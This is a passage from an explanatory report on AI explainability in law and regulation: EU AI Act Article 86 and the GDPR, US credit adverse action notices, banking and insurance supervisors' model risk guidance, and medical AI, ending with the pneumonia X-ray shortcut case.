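Article 86 applies to the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, except those that run critical infrastructure. The annex covers uses such as hiring, education and public benefits. It also covers credit scoring, but Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. An applicant rejected by the bank because of a fraud alert may therefore have no claim under Article 86.

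Article 86 also doesn't apply where another EU law already provides the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, considers its practical significance limited, partly because the Court of Justice has interpreted the GDPR so broadly. For loans, the article now also overlaps with the EU's new consumer credit directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. When a lender's assessment is even partly automated, the directive entitles people to a clear explanation, to give their own view and to ask for a review. Article 86 may matter more to rejected job applicants, who have no equivalent of the credit directive.

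### Does Article 86 apply yet?

On paper, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but an amendment has raised doubt about this. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the main rules for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the new list of dates does not postpone it. The *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the privacy think tank FPF, also shows the general starting date unchanged. Before the amendment, Austria's social affairs ministry, Sozialministerium (2025), had told consumers that they would have the right from August 2026.

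A bank could still argue that the right doesn't yet cover any system. The rules that classify a system as high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III, which has been postponed, so perhaps no system is legally high-risk until December 2027. The applicant could reply that Annex III already names credit scoring and that lawmakers chose exactly which parts to delay. They said they did so because technical standards were late and national authorities were being set up slowly, but a bank can explain why it refused someone without technical standards.

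The bank's other argument could still apply after that date. Under the amended Article 111, if a high-risk system was already in service before the high-risk rules start, the Act applies to its operator only if the system's design later changes significantly. A bank that installed its scoring model in 2026 and never significantly changed its design might never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The text favours the applicant on the starting date, but the bank has the stronger argument about older systems. Until a court decides, people can invoke Article 86, but many may in practice have to wait until at least December 2027.

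### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The data protection articles may change too, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a separate package of amendments to the EU's data laws. Article 22 now works as a general ban with exceptions. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian employees in Brussels, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon the ban and make automated decisions easier. In *Protecting EU data and privacy rights in the Digital Omnibus*, the consumer organisation BEUC asks lawmakers to reject new restrictions on the right of access, which CK relied on.

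Member states resisted some of this. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that an early compromise draft dropped the proposed weakening of Article 22. The member states agreed their joint position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), the European Parliament should settle its position in February, and the two will then negotiate. For now, CK still has the rights the Court described.

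### Specific reasons in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must send the applicant an adverse action notice, normally within 30 days, that either states its reasons or tells her that she can ask for them. Any statement of reasons must contain the "specific reasons" for the refusal. The duty also covers some other unfavorable decisions, such as closing an account.

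Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that denies credit to give the principal reasons. It expressly rejects two common evasions: saying that the applicant did not meet the lender's internal standards, or that she failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, and that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. A lender can't leave out a principal reason because it is embarrassing or sounds odd, so if the age of the applicant's car was one of them, the notice has to mention it.

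This notice breaks the rule:

> Thank you for applying for a personal loan. Unfortunately, your application did not achieve the score required by our lending policy, and we are unable to approve it at this time.

The applicant learns nothing from it that she could dispute or change. For the applicant with $20,000 of debt, a notice that states the reason properly might read:

> We have refused your application for a personal loan. The main reason is the amount you owe on existing loans and credit cards, which your credit report shows as $20,000. The credit bureau named below supplied the report, but it did not make this decision and cannot explain it. You have 60 days to request a free copy of the report, and you can dispute anything in it that is inaccurate or incomplete.

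A complete notice also gives contact details and a standard statement about discrimination. If the lender used a credit score from a bureau, the notice includes the score and the main factors that lowered it. The requirement to disclose the score and these factors comes from another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which applies when a lender uses a credit report.

The second notice goes further than Regulation B requires. Under the commentary, a lender need not describe how or why a factor hurt the applicant, so "length of residence" can be enough without saying that the residence was too short. The lender also doesn't have to say how much less debt would have been acceptable. The Court of Justice thought that information might satisfy the GDPR, and a refused applicant would probably find it the most useful part of the letter.

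The commentary also limits the lender's choice of reference customer. In the SHAP example, that choice (Alan or Beth) decided whether the applicant's debt or her income was to blame. A lender may compare her with applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with all applicants, or use any method that gives much the same results. Alan, who scored exactly 50, fits the first description, but Beth does not. The lender still has some choice, because the two permitted comparisons can give different results.

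### The consumer bureau's circulars

In May 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, said in a circular that lenders can't use a complex algorithm if doing so leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding their own model is no defence. A footnote warned that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders would have to validate the approximation, which might be impossible for models that are hard to interpret.

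In a second circular, in September 2023, the bureau told lenders that they could not simply tick the nearest item on its sample form, a checklist of common reasons such as insufficient income. If an algorithm had refused someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate explanation. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where she shopped or what she bought, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender might have to name the type of business or goods.

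In May 2025, under new leadership, the bureau withdrew both circulars along with dozens of other guidance documents. The statute, Regulation B and the official commentary remained, and none of them exempts complex models, so the main point of the 2022 circular still follows from the law. The withdrawal matters more for the 2023 circular, because people can reasonably disagree about how specific a "specific reason" has to be. A lender that writes "purchasing history" is now less likely to face action by the bureau, but an applicant can still sue, and a court might interpret the statute as the bureau did in the circular.

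### Do lenders comply, and do the reasons help?

Public evidence on compliance comes mostly from cases that went wrong. In January 2025 the bureau reported that its examiners had told some lenders with complex scoring models to test whether their method of selecting reasons picked the right ones. That July the student lender Earnest paid $2.5 million to settle claims by the Massachusetts attorney general about its lending, including its use of AI models. One claim was that its refusal notices gave inaccurate reasons. Such cases show that failures occur, but they can't be used to estimate what share of notices is wrong. Applicants are also unlikely to complain about a false reason that sounds plausible.

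The American notice is best at helping people find errors in their data. In a 2012 Federal Trade Commission study, 1,001 people checked their credit reports with the researchers' help. About a fifth had an error that a credit bureau corrected after they disputed it, and around 5% moved into a better risk category as a result, which could mean cheaper loans. An applicant whose notice names the debt and the bureau knows where to look for such an error. The study doesn't show how many people would look without help, and its participants hadn't been prompted to check by a refusal.

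If her data are correct but she thinks the model is unfair, the notice helps her less. She can sue for discrimination, but the statute gives her no right to have a person reconsider the application. The GDPR gives people that right, though some have needed lawyers and years of litigation to use it. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes how Uber drivers used access requests to defend their rights as workers. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam ordered Uber to explain automated decisions to drivers whose accounts it had deactivated, after finding that human involvement in those decisions was little more than symbolic. Later that year a lower court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply.

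The drivers had the support of an organisation. According to a European Trade Union Institute study reported by Turki, the proposed GDPR changes would weaken the data rights of all workers in the EU. If companies could refuse more access requests, people would lose the means of finding out that an automated decision had been made, and a right to contest it would be of little use.

### Are automated decisions held to a higher standard than human ones?

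A loan officer who refuses an applicant on instinct owes her no explanation under Article 15 of the GDPR. The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people often demand transparency from algorithms that they would never expect of each other. Lipton observed that an officer's reasons are post hoc too, and psychologists have known since the 1970s that people often give confident but false accounts of why they did something. If the law burdens only automated decisions, a bank may keep its officers even where a model would be more accurate and treat applicants more equally, or it could pay someone to approve whatever the model recommends.

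How far the objection succeeds depends on the rule.

| Rule | Decisions that trigger the duty | Who must explain | Applies if a person decides unaided? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Solely automated, with serious effects | The company that controls the processing | No |
| Consumer credit directive | Credit assessments that involve automated processing | The lender | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Based on the output of a high-risk system | The deployer | No |
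| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Refusals of credit and some other adverse decisions | The lender | Yes |

The American rule holds human and automated decisions to the same standard. When an officer makes the decision, the notice must give the factors in the applicant's record that the officer actually reviewed. Lenders have worked under this rule for decades, which suggests that a law can require reasons without favouring either people or machines.

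It is also reasonable to expect more accurate reasons for a model's decision than for a person's. A prejudiced loan officer affects only the people that officer sees, and a refused applicant can try another branch. A model applies the same mistake to everyone. CK's phone operator bought its score from an agency, and if other companies use the same agency, a refused applicant may meet the same mistake at each of them. A model is also much easier to test, because the bank can run it again with one fact changed, whereas a loan officer can't forget the case and decide it afresh.

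These replies justify requiring a company to test its explanations and to say what would have changed the result, but not to give a full account of a model's inner workings. The Court of Justice did not demand such an account, and no loan officer has ever given an applicant a full account of their own thinking. The replies also don't answer the part of the objection about human decisions. An applicant turned down by a loan officer in Vienna who used no software may need a reason as much as CK did, but none of the three European rules in the table entitles her to one.

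## What do bank and insurance supervisors want explained?

A bank supervisor wants to know whether a bank understands its models well enough to avoid losing a lot of money through them, and who is accountable for the results. It rarely needs to know why the bank refused a particular applicant. Much of the official guidance on this predates the current generation of AI and doesn't mention explainability, but a bank that can't explain a model will have trouble following that guidance.

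### How a bank manages the risk of its models

Model risk management is the set of procedures a bank or insurer uses to test, document and challenge its models. The risk is that decisions based on a model will lose money, either because the model is wrong or because someone uses it for a job it doesn't suit. For example, a good model of car loans becomes risky when the bank uses it for mortgages.

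Suppose the bank builds a new credit model. It records the model in an inventory, which lists what each model does, who is responsible for it and its known limits. It also gives the model a risk rating, based on how complex the model is and how much depends on it. A higher rating means closer scrutiny at every later stage.

The developers state what the model is for, choose the data and the method, and write down their assumptions. At this stage, explanation mostly means documentation. A reader should be able to tell why they chose this method over a simpler one and which applicants the model doesn't suit.

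Validators who did not build the model then test it, normally before the bank starts using it. They compare its predictions with real outcomes and assess its conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design makes sense. To assess the design, they need a global explanation. Suppose a plot shows that the estimated risk rises with debt up to $50,000 and then falls. A validator would ask why more debt should make a borrower less risky. The developers might discover that the bank had lent to people with such large debts only if they also owned valuable property. The pattern in the data is real, but it would mislead the bank once heavily indebted people without property began to apply. Comparing predictions with outcomes on past loans would not have revealed the problem, because the data included few or no such borrowers. The developers could add property to the model, force the estimated risk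 to rise with debt, or avoid using the model for such applicants.

Supervisors call this kind of questioning "effective challenge". The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) says the people who do it need expertise, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get a model changed. A junior validator who is right about the debts may still lose the argument to the department that wants to launch the product.

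Whoever approves the model may limit its use, and the loan officers need to know those limits and how to read any explanations they are shown. The bank then monitors the results. If the model predicted 200 defaults among 5,000 loans and there were 300, the bank can see the error without an explanation. An explanation can help it find the cause, such as a change in the kind of people applying, and decide whether to adjust or rebuild the model. Finally, internal auditors check that everyone followed the procedure, but they generally don't repeat the validators' work.

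### How a supervisor's interest differs from a customer's

The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) sets standards for the authorities that oversee insurers. Its *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2025) warns that an insurer that doesn't understand its model may charge too little. Suppose a model charges each of 10,000 young drivers $600 a year when their claims will average $700. The insurer loses $1 million a year. Customers have no reason to complain, so the insurer would never find the error if it only explained decisions to people who asked.

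The opposite mistake matters more to customers. A bank whose model rejects many good borrowers gives up some profit but stays solvent, so a supervisor concerned only with soundness has little reason to object. Authorities that protect consumers do have a reason, and in many countries the insurance supervisor is responsible for both soundness and consumer protection.

Supervisors are also concerned about capital, the shareholders' money that banks must use to fund part of their lending and that absorbs losses. Some large banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they need, and if a model understates risk, the bank can hold too little. In 2001, when the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, was first preparing to allow such models, it warned that a black box the bank's staff don't understand well gives no confidence in the results. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues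 cite this warning in the Financial Stability Institute paper whose definitions appeared earlier.

A board can leave the modelling to specialists, but it remains accountable for the decisions. The IAIS therefore wants directors and senior managers to understand an important system's risks and limitations well enough to challenge its output. They don't need to follow the mathematics, but a vendor's assurance of accuracy would be a poor answer to a supervisor after a large loss.

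These interests call for different explanations. The IAIS recommends plain language for customers and technical information for auditors and supervisors, such as how the insurer collected its data, which features matter most and why the developers made their choices. In one of its sample explanations for customers, which uses SHAP, driving history has a 40% impact on the premium, the type of vehicle 30% and location 20%. The customer can't tell whether each factor raised or lowered the premium, or whom the insurer compared her with. As the example of Alan and Beth showed, a different comparison could change the percentages. A supervisor would want to know how the insurer chose the comparison, and whether the model prices whole groups of drivers correctly.

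Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that FINMA, the Swiss supervisor, examined explainability in more depth where firms had to justify decisions to clients, investors, auditors or FINMA itself. It looked at what drove the results and how the system behaved under different conditions, to judge whether the results were plausible and robust.

### Requirements that never mention explainability

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed six sets of guidance on model risk from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the United States. Only a couple mentioned explainability. The others implied it, because a bank could hardly meet their requirements without some way of explaining its models. Boards must understand models well enough to challenge them, developers must document the logic and assumptions, and validators must judge whether the design is sound. In guidance from 2011, American supervisors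 also expected the staff who use a model to question its assumptions when the results look wrong.

A small decision tree meets all these requirements easily, but a neural network with millions of parameters may not. Its developers can document how they trained it without being able to explain why large debts lower its risk estimate. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues doubt that a bank using such a model could comply if a supervisor insists on knowing exactly how the inputs produced the output.

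The risk ratings make this harder because complexity raises a model's rating, and supervisors in Britain count poor explainability as part of complexity. A higher rating brings more demands for documentation, validation and challenge. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find it somewhat ironic that the guidance makes explainability more important for the models that lack it.

There is a good case for reviewing opaque models more closely, just as an engineer would inspect an unfamiliar bridge design more carefully than a familiar one. In practice, the ratings discourage opacity. A bank that picks a readable model gets a quicker review, and a bank that picks a black box has to believe the extra accuracy is worth the added scrutiny. The arrangement fails when the bank can't meet the demands however hard it tries, because the ratings then effectively ban the model without any supervisor having openly decided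 to.

Models from outside suppliers are the hardest case. A vendor may refuse to reveal its code, its training data or even its method, so the bank's validators have little to examine. The 2011 American guidance let banks rely more on sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs and observing the effect) and benchmarking (comparing the model with another one). Japan's supervisor accepts validation based on the best information available. The United Arab Emirates is much stricter and treats a supplier's model as unfit for use if the bank doesn't fully understand it. That rule, read literally, would exclude every large language model, since even their developers don't fully understand them.

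### Accepting less explanation for better performance

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, writing in their own names and not for the Bank for International Settlements, propose a compromise. Supervisors could first require developers to justify a complex model by showing how much better it performs than simpler alternatives in various scenarios. They could then go further and grant waivers to models that don't fully meet the explainability standard.

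A model would qualify only if it was clearly and significantly better than simpler ones and fell only a little short of the standard. The supervisor would also consider how much harm the model could do. In return, the bank would accept safeguards, such as frequent tests of how stable the model's results are, closer monitoring, better control of its data and more human oversight. The bank might also need a circuit breaker, which would automatically stop the model in extreme conditions. For the most important uses, the bank would have to be ready to stop using the model quickly.

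The main argument for waivers is that a better model is itself a protection. If a black box predicts defaults more accurately than a scorecard, refusing it leaves the bank with more bad loans. Requiring results to make sense to people can also exclude correct ones. International rules require a bank's capital estimates to be "plausible and intuitive", but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite Dutch regulators who have pointed out that an unintuitive AI estimate sometimes turns out to be better.

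But the falling risk above $50,000 of debt was unintuitive too, and it was a mistake. Performance tests can't always separate discoveries from mistakes, particularly when both fit the past data. The heart attack models described earlier scored better when two of their features partly revealed the outcome they were predicting. If a bank's new model had a similar flaw and its old scorecard did not, the new model would seem far better, and the bank could get a waiver because of the flaw.

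The safeguards have weaknesses as well. Monitoring is slow to reveal problems when loans take years to go bad. Human oversight can fail, as in many of the experiments described earlier, where people followed wrong advice from AI even when they were free to overrule it. Stability tests would catch a model that gives erratic results but not one that makes the same mistake every time. The circuit breaker is probably the most useful safeguard, as long as the bank keeps an older model ready to take over.

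For models that determine capital, the proposal is stricter. A supervisor could allow them only for certain kinds of loan, or impose a higher output floor. An output floor prevents a bank's own model from reducing its capital requirement below a set percentage of what the regulators' standard formula would give. That percentage is 72.5% under Basel III, the current international standards. The table shows how this would work with an invented floor of 85% and an invented bank that must hold capital equal to 8% of its risk-weighted assets, which are its loans adjusted for risk.

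| Calculation | Risk-weighted assets | Minimum capital |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators' standard formula | $8.0 billion | $640 million |
| The bank's AI model, with no floor | $5.0 billion | $400 million |
| The AI model with a floor of 72.5% | $5.8 billion | $464 million |
| The AI model with a floor of 85% | $6.8 billion | $544 million |

The floor works even if nobody understands the model. Under the higher floor, the bank must hold $544 million however badly the model understates the risk. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues want to preserve banks' incentive to develop better models, but once the floor applies, a lower estimate of risk doesn't further reduce the capital the bank must hold, even if the estimate is correct. A floor on the total also won't stop the bank from lending too much to a group whose risk the model understates, or protect a customer whom the model treats unfairly.

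### The American guidance of 2026

In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other federal bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, with SR 26-2. The new guidance keeps the basic cycle of development, validation and monitoring, and it applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

SR 26-2 gives validators more freedom in judging conceptual soundness. They may examine the theory behind a model, but the Federal Reserve considers other assessments, such as interpretability measures and benchmarking, more practical for some models. This is a sensible concession, because a model built from thousands of decision trees has no theory to examine in the way that an economist's equation does. An interpretability measure such as SHAP might reveal the strange treatment of large debts, but benchmarking would reveal it only if the comparison model handled those debts differently,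 and a model trained on the same loans could easily share the fault. A bank that used only benchmarking could therefore validate a model without anyone explaining it.

The guidance also isn't enforceable. Supervisors will not criticise a bank just for failing to follow it, although they can act if poor management of a model breaks the law or leads to unsafe practices. A supervisor who finds a large bank running a credit model that nobody there understands would therefore have to argue that this was unsafe in itself. That would be easy to argue after a big loss, but supervisors would prefer to make the case before one.

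The biggest gap in SR 26-2 is generative and agentic AI, which the regulators left out because they consider it too new and fast-changing. Banks must decide for themselves how to control it. The definition of a model also excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The earlier section on wider tasks described a bank whose agent reads an applicant's file and fills in a worksheet, which a fixed formula turns into a score. The agent falls outside the guidance, and the formula may too if the bank's managers made up its weights. The whole process would then be outside the official guidance on model risk, even though it is easier to check in one way, because a loan officer can correct the worksheet.

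The regulators' caution is understandable, because rules written for a scoring model would fit an agent badly. But a bank that follows the guidance closely will have thorough procedures for its scorecards and will have to devise its own for its agents.

### Canada, Britain and Singapore

In Canada, by contrast, explainability comes up at almost every stage of a model's life under *Guideline E-23*, from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI). The guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027 for all federally regulated banks and insurers. Before a model is built, its owner considers how much explainability the use requires. The developers work to standards that may vary with the model's purpose, autonomy and effect on customers. Reviewers then check whether the outputs are explainable enough, and at deployment the firm passes explanations on to the people who need them.

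OSFI gave firms the extra guidance on explainability they had asked for, but rejected some of their requests about vendors. In a letter published with the guideline, it refused to make exceptions for black-box models from outside suppliers or for suppliers unwilling to share documentation. It also refused a grace period for validating suppliers' updates after they go live, though firms may adopt a policy that permits limited use before validation is complete. When asked how its expectations differ for generative AI and traditional models, OSFI replied that the same principles apply whatever the method. A firm that uses a language model only to summarise documents can give it a low risk rating and do less work to meet those expectations.

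OSFI's refusals to make exceptions put pressure on banks and insurers that they may not be able to pass on to vendors. A global vendor may not open its records for one Canadian insurer, but it might if every Canadian institution needed the same documents. That is the best argument for allowing no exceptions. The guideline still has some flexibility. A firm may approve a model with known weaknesses if it has measures to compensate for them, or if the people responsible provide a justification. The second option could let a bank leave a model unexplained if it justifies doing so in writing.

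Britain relies on general principles. Its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, published principles for managing model risk in 2023. Banks and insurers that met the PRA in late 2025 saw no immediate need for AI-specific rules, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026). Separate meetings with chief risk officers covered how to apply the principles, including on explainability. In an April 2026 letter, the Bank of England listed explainability among the topics its AI Consortium, a group of public and private bodies, is working on.

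Singapore's central bank, which also supervises financial firms, observed in a 2024 paper cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues that the industry lacks established methods for explaining the outputs of generative AI or assessing their fairness. For some new uses, firms also struggle to find correct answers to test against. The central bank's principles therefore matter most after an AI-driven decision, because they give the people affected a way to ask questions, appeal and request a review.

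| Guidance | Who it covers | Role of explainability | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, SR 26-2 | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | One of several options for validators | Excluded |
| Canada, E-23 | Federally regulated banks and insurers | Part of most stages, in proportion to risk | Included |
| Britain, PRA principles | Banks that use their own models to calculate capital | Low explainability makes a model count as more complex | No separate rules |
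| IAIS application paper | Insurers, through their national supervisors | Insurers should be able to explain outcomes | Included |

### What insurance supervisors ask for

The IAIS wants supervisors to require that insurers can "meaningfully explain" the outcomes of their AI systems, especially where these affect customers, solvency or legal duties. Its paper advises supervisors on how to apply existing principles and gives insurers several ways to comply. Insurers can use only simple, explainable systems, or keep a traditional model for decisions and use complex AI to challenge and refine it. They can also use a complex system with tools such as SHAP or LIME, as long as they document the tools' limitations.

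The second option, using a neural network to improve a readable model, deserves more attention than it usually gets. An insurer's traditional model might charge all drivers aged 20 to 25 the same, while a neural network shows that those who drive mostly at night make many more claims. Actuaries can test this pattern on other data and, if it holds, add night driving to the readable model. The insurer then gets much of the neural network's benefit and can still use the formula to explain every premium.

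For high-risk uses, the IAIS also wants insurers to write down the causal relationships that a model seems to imply, so that managers can discuss whether they make sense and are lawful. This resembles the validator's question about large debts, but the wording needs care because a model that charges more in one district is using a correlation, which may not show whether living there causes accidents. Insurers can treat the implied causes as suspicions to investigate, but presenting them to customers as fact would be dangerous.

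The IAIS accepts that some systems, such as those that combine images, audio and text, may never be as explainable as supervisors would like. For these it suggests human oversight and other limits on the system, or a simpler model if the risks are high. The Global Federation of Insurance Associations (GFIA) responded to the IAIS draft in *AI supervision of the insurance industry must be ‘balanced and proportionate’* (2025), warning that overly prescriptive guidance could soon be obsolete and hold the industry back. The final paper partly meets that objection by offering a choice of options.

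### How well do firms understand their AI?

In the UK, 118 firms responded to *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Of those using or planning to use AI, 46% reported only a partial understanding of the AI technologies they used, and 34% reported a complete one. The survey attributes the partial understanding largely to models from outside suppliers, which accounted for a third of all uses, up from 17% in 2022.

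Among firms already using AI, 81% had some method of explaining it, and more than half had three or more. Together, these figures mean that at least some firms were using explanation tools on AI they only partly understood. This can happen because tools such as SHAP can show a bank which inputs moved a supplier's score, but not what data the supplier trained the model on or whether last week's update changed it.

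It is harder to believe the 34% of firms that claimed complete understanding, because nearly a third of all the uses in the survey relied on gradient boosting, a family of methods that includes XGBoost and produces models nobody can read. These firms probably meant that they knew how they had built and tested their systems. That knowledge is useful, but the systems could still easily behave in ways the firms don't expect.

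The Bank of England published a newer survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), in October. Jakubowski's *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (2026) puts adoption at 86%, compared with 75% two years earlier. The other figures here come from 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. About 100 firms completed all the questions. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms reported a deep understanding of these outside systems, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances.

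The figures suggest that model risk management is weakest where firms are most dependent, though they don't prove that understanding has fallen, because the questions differ from those of 2024. A validator is supposed to challenge a model independently, whereas a supplier that promises its model is safe has the most to gain from the sale. The survey also found that 80% of firms had deployed agents but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. That caution may be the main protection for now, but it will offer less protection if firms start to trust agents without understanding them.

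Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that explainability was the top issue between firms and regulators in a 2025 survey of AI in finance by the consultancy EY and the Institute of International Finance, an industry association. The survey shows that firms and supervisors both find the subject difficult, but not that supervisors have blocked many models because of it. Gibson (2026), in *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI*, describes research by FT Longitude, SAS and Microsoft which found that banks' governance of AI isn't keeping up with adoption. SAS and Microsoft have an interest in that result, since both sell software to banks and SAS sells tools for this problem.

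### Better models, delays or paperwork?

The Bank of England's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026) gives some evidence that cautious risk departments and traditional validation methods were slowing the introduction of AI. Firms wanted supervisors to update their expectations on testing and outcomes, but there was little demand for new rules, so much of the delay seems to come from how banks interpret the existing ones. Risk officers are probably more likely to lose their jobs for approving a bad model than for delaying a good one by six months.

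A delay can be worth its cost. In an earlier example, a new credit model saved a bank $200,000 a month, so delaying it two months for validation would cost $400,000. If the validators have a 10% chance of finding a fault that would have lost the bank $5 million, the expected saving is $500,000 and the bank should wait. If they spend those two months describing a supplier's model that nobody can test, the bank loses $400,000 and gets only a written description of the model.

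Whether validators find real faults depends partly on their tools. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that every explanation method has pros and cons, and suggest that supervisors may need to require several methods for a complex model. That could help validators, who know the model and can run further tests when the methods disagree. It would help less if a bank buys a set of tools, files their output and assumes it has met the requirement.

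Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that a supervisor may not fully understand a model even when a bank has documented how it works. They cite an estimate that people can grasp only about seven rules at once. They want supervisors to train their staff, since even readable models can be hard to follow. A 300-page validation report may satisfy every item on a checklist without helping the board, the validator or the supervisor predict when the model will fail.

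There is little direct evidence that explanation requirements have improved models, partly because banks keep their validation reports confidential. They plausibly help when validators can examine the data and have the power to change the model, as with the large debts. For models from outside suppliers, where many firms rely on assurances, the requirements are more likely to produce paperwork than better models.

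Supervisors could now test whether explanations help firms find faults in their models. OSFI could record how many models Canadian firms changed or rejected because of something an explanation revealed, before and after May 2027, along with how long approval took and how the models performed later. American regulators could collect the same records from large banks for the period since April 2026 and check whether banks that switched to benchmarking missed faults that interpretability measures would have caught. Supervisors would learn more from these records than from another survey of how well firms think they understand their models.

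## In medicine, is an explanation worth more than proof that the tool works?

For most decisions about treatment, proof that an AI tool works is worth more than an explanation of its advice. In most experiments so far, doctors became more accurate mainly because of the AI's predictions, and explanations did little to protect them from wrong ones. Explanations have been more useful to researchers looking for faults in a model. They still have legal value in the United States, because software whose advice a doctor can check may escape regulation as a medical device.

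### The case for putting accuracy first

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and scientists still aren't sure why lithium steadies the mood of people with bipolar disorder. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used such cases to argue that validated accuracy matters more than explanation in medical AI. *"Just" accuracy?*, a reply to this view, quotes his remark that "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque" decisions are commonplace in medicine. Doctors often act on an observed association without a theory of why it holds.

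Convincing explanations have also misled doctors. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because survivors with irregular heartbeats are more likely to die. In a large trial, two of the drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but patients taking them died at more than twice the rate of patients on a placebo.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021 that current explanation methods can't justify a result for a single patient. Much medical AI analyses images, and the usual explanation is a heatmap, which colours the parts of the image that most influenced the model. A highlighted patch of lung shows the doctor where the important information was, but not whether the model responded to the haze of pneumonia, the edge of the heart or a flaw in the image. Doctors tend to assume it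 was the feature they would have looked for themselves. Ghassemi and her co-authors recommend thorough testing instead, including on patients from other hospitals, and would keep explanations mainly for developers and auditors. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) finds similar problems in cancer imaging, where explanations can be unstable and may not match the model's logic.

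The comparison with drugs has a weakness, though. Researchers can judge aspirin and lithium by what happens to the patients who take them, but developers usually judge an AI model by how often it was right on past records. The pneumonia model with the asthma problem could pass that test. London's argument therefore applies much better to a tool that has improved patients' health in a trial than to one that has only matched old diagnoses.

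### Why patients and doctors may still need reasons

*AI in Cardiac Imaging* raises the question of how patients can give meaningful consent to the use of an algorithm whose workings are unclear. Patients already consent to general anaesthesia, although scientists still debate how it works. A patient deciding whether to have an operation that a tool recommends mostly needs to know the risks, the alternatives and how often the tool is wrong about people like her. She can learn that error rate from tests of the tool, but not from a heatmap.

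The same paper accepts that doctors' reasons are often post hoc too, but notes that patients can talk with their doctors. A patient can ask whether the advice would change if she lost weight or waited six months. A language model can also answer such questions, but its answers may be plausible without being faithful.

Doctors also worry about liability. A doctor who follows bad advice from a tool may have to justify that decision in court, and *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* (2025) argues that this prospect affects doctors' behavior. It recommends that tools let doctors reconstruct which factors were crucial to an output, so that they can evaluate the conclusion. But a doctor who had an explanation and missed the mistake in it could look more careless than one who had only a number.

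Reasons matter more when people disagree about what a hospital should be trying to do. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) discusses disputes over withdrawing treatment that doctors believe can't help. A key cause is that doctors don't make clear whether they are stopping because the treatment won't work or because resources are scarce. Neither a model's estimate that a patient has a 3% chance of survival nor a list of the features behind that estimate would show which reason applies, so the doctors have to explain it themselves.

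*"Just" accuracy?* argues that fairness requires explanations when AI helps to allocate scarce medical resources. Suppose two patients need the same liver, and a model correctly predicts that one of them would live longer with it. If the prediction depends on the other patient's poverty, its accuracy doesn't settle whether poverty is an acceptable reason to refuse him the liver. This is another case of what Doshi-Velez and Kim call incompleteness, because a trial can show that a tool achieves its goal but not that the hospital chose the right goal.

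### A model that recognised hospitals

The best-supported argument for explanations is that they can help detect errors. Gilpin and colleagues warned of a cancer classifier that relies on the hospital's name on the scan, and something similar has happened with chest X-rays.

In 2018 John Zech and colleagues reported training neural networks to detect pneumonia in X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH images, so a model could do well by identifying an image's source. The researchers trained another network to identify the source, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time. Heatmaps showed that it relied partly on the corners of the images, where radiographers place metal markers to indicate left and right.

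Predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone would have scored 0.86 on the accuracy measure used in the heart attack study. The pneumonia network scored 0.93 on new images from the same two sources, but only 0.82 on images from a third source, in Indiana, where it could no longer use the hospital to predict pneumonia.

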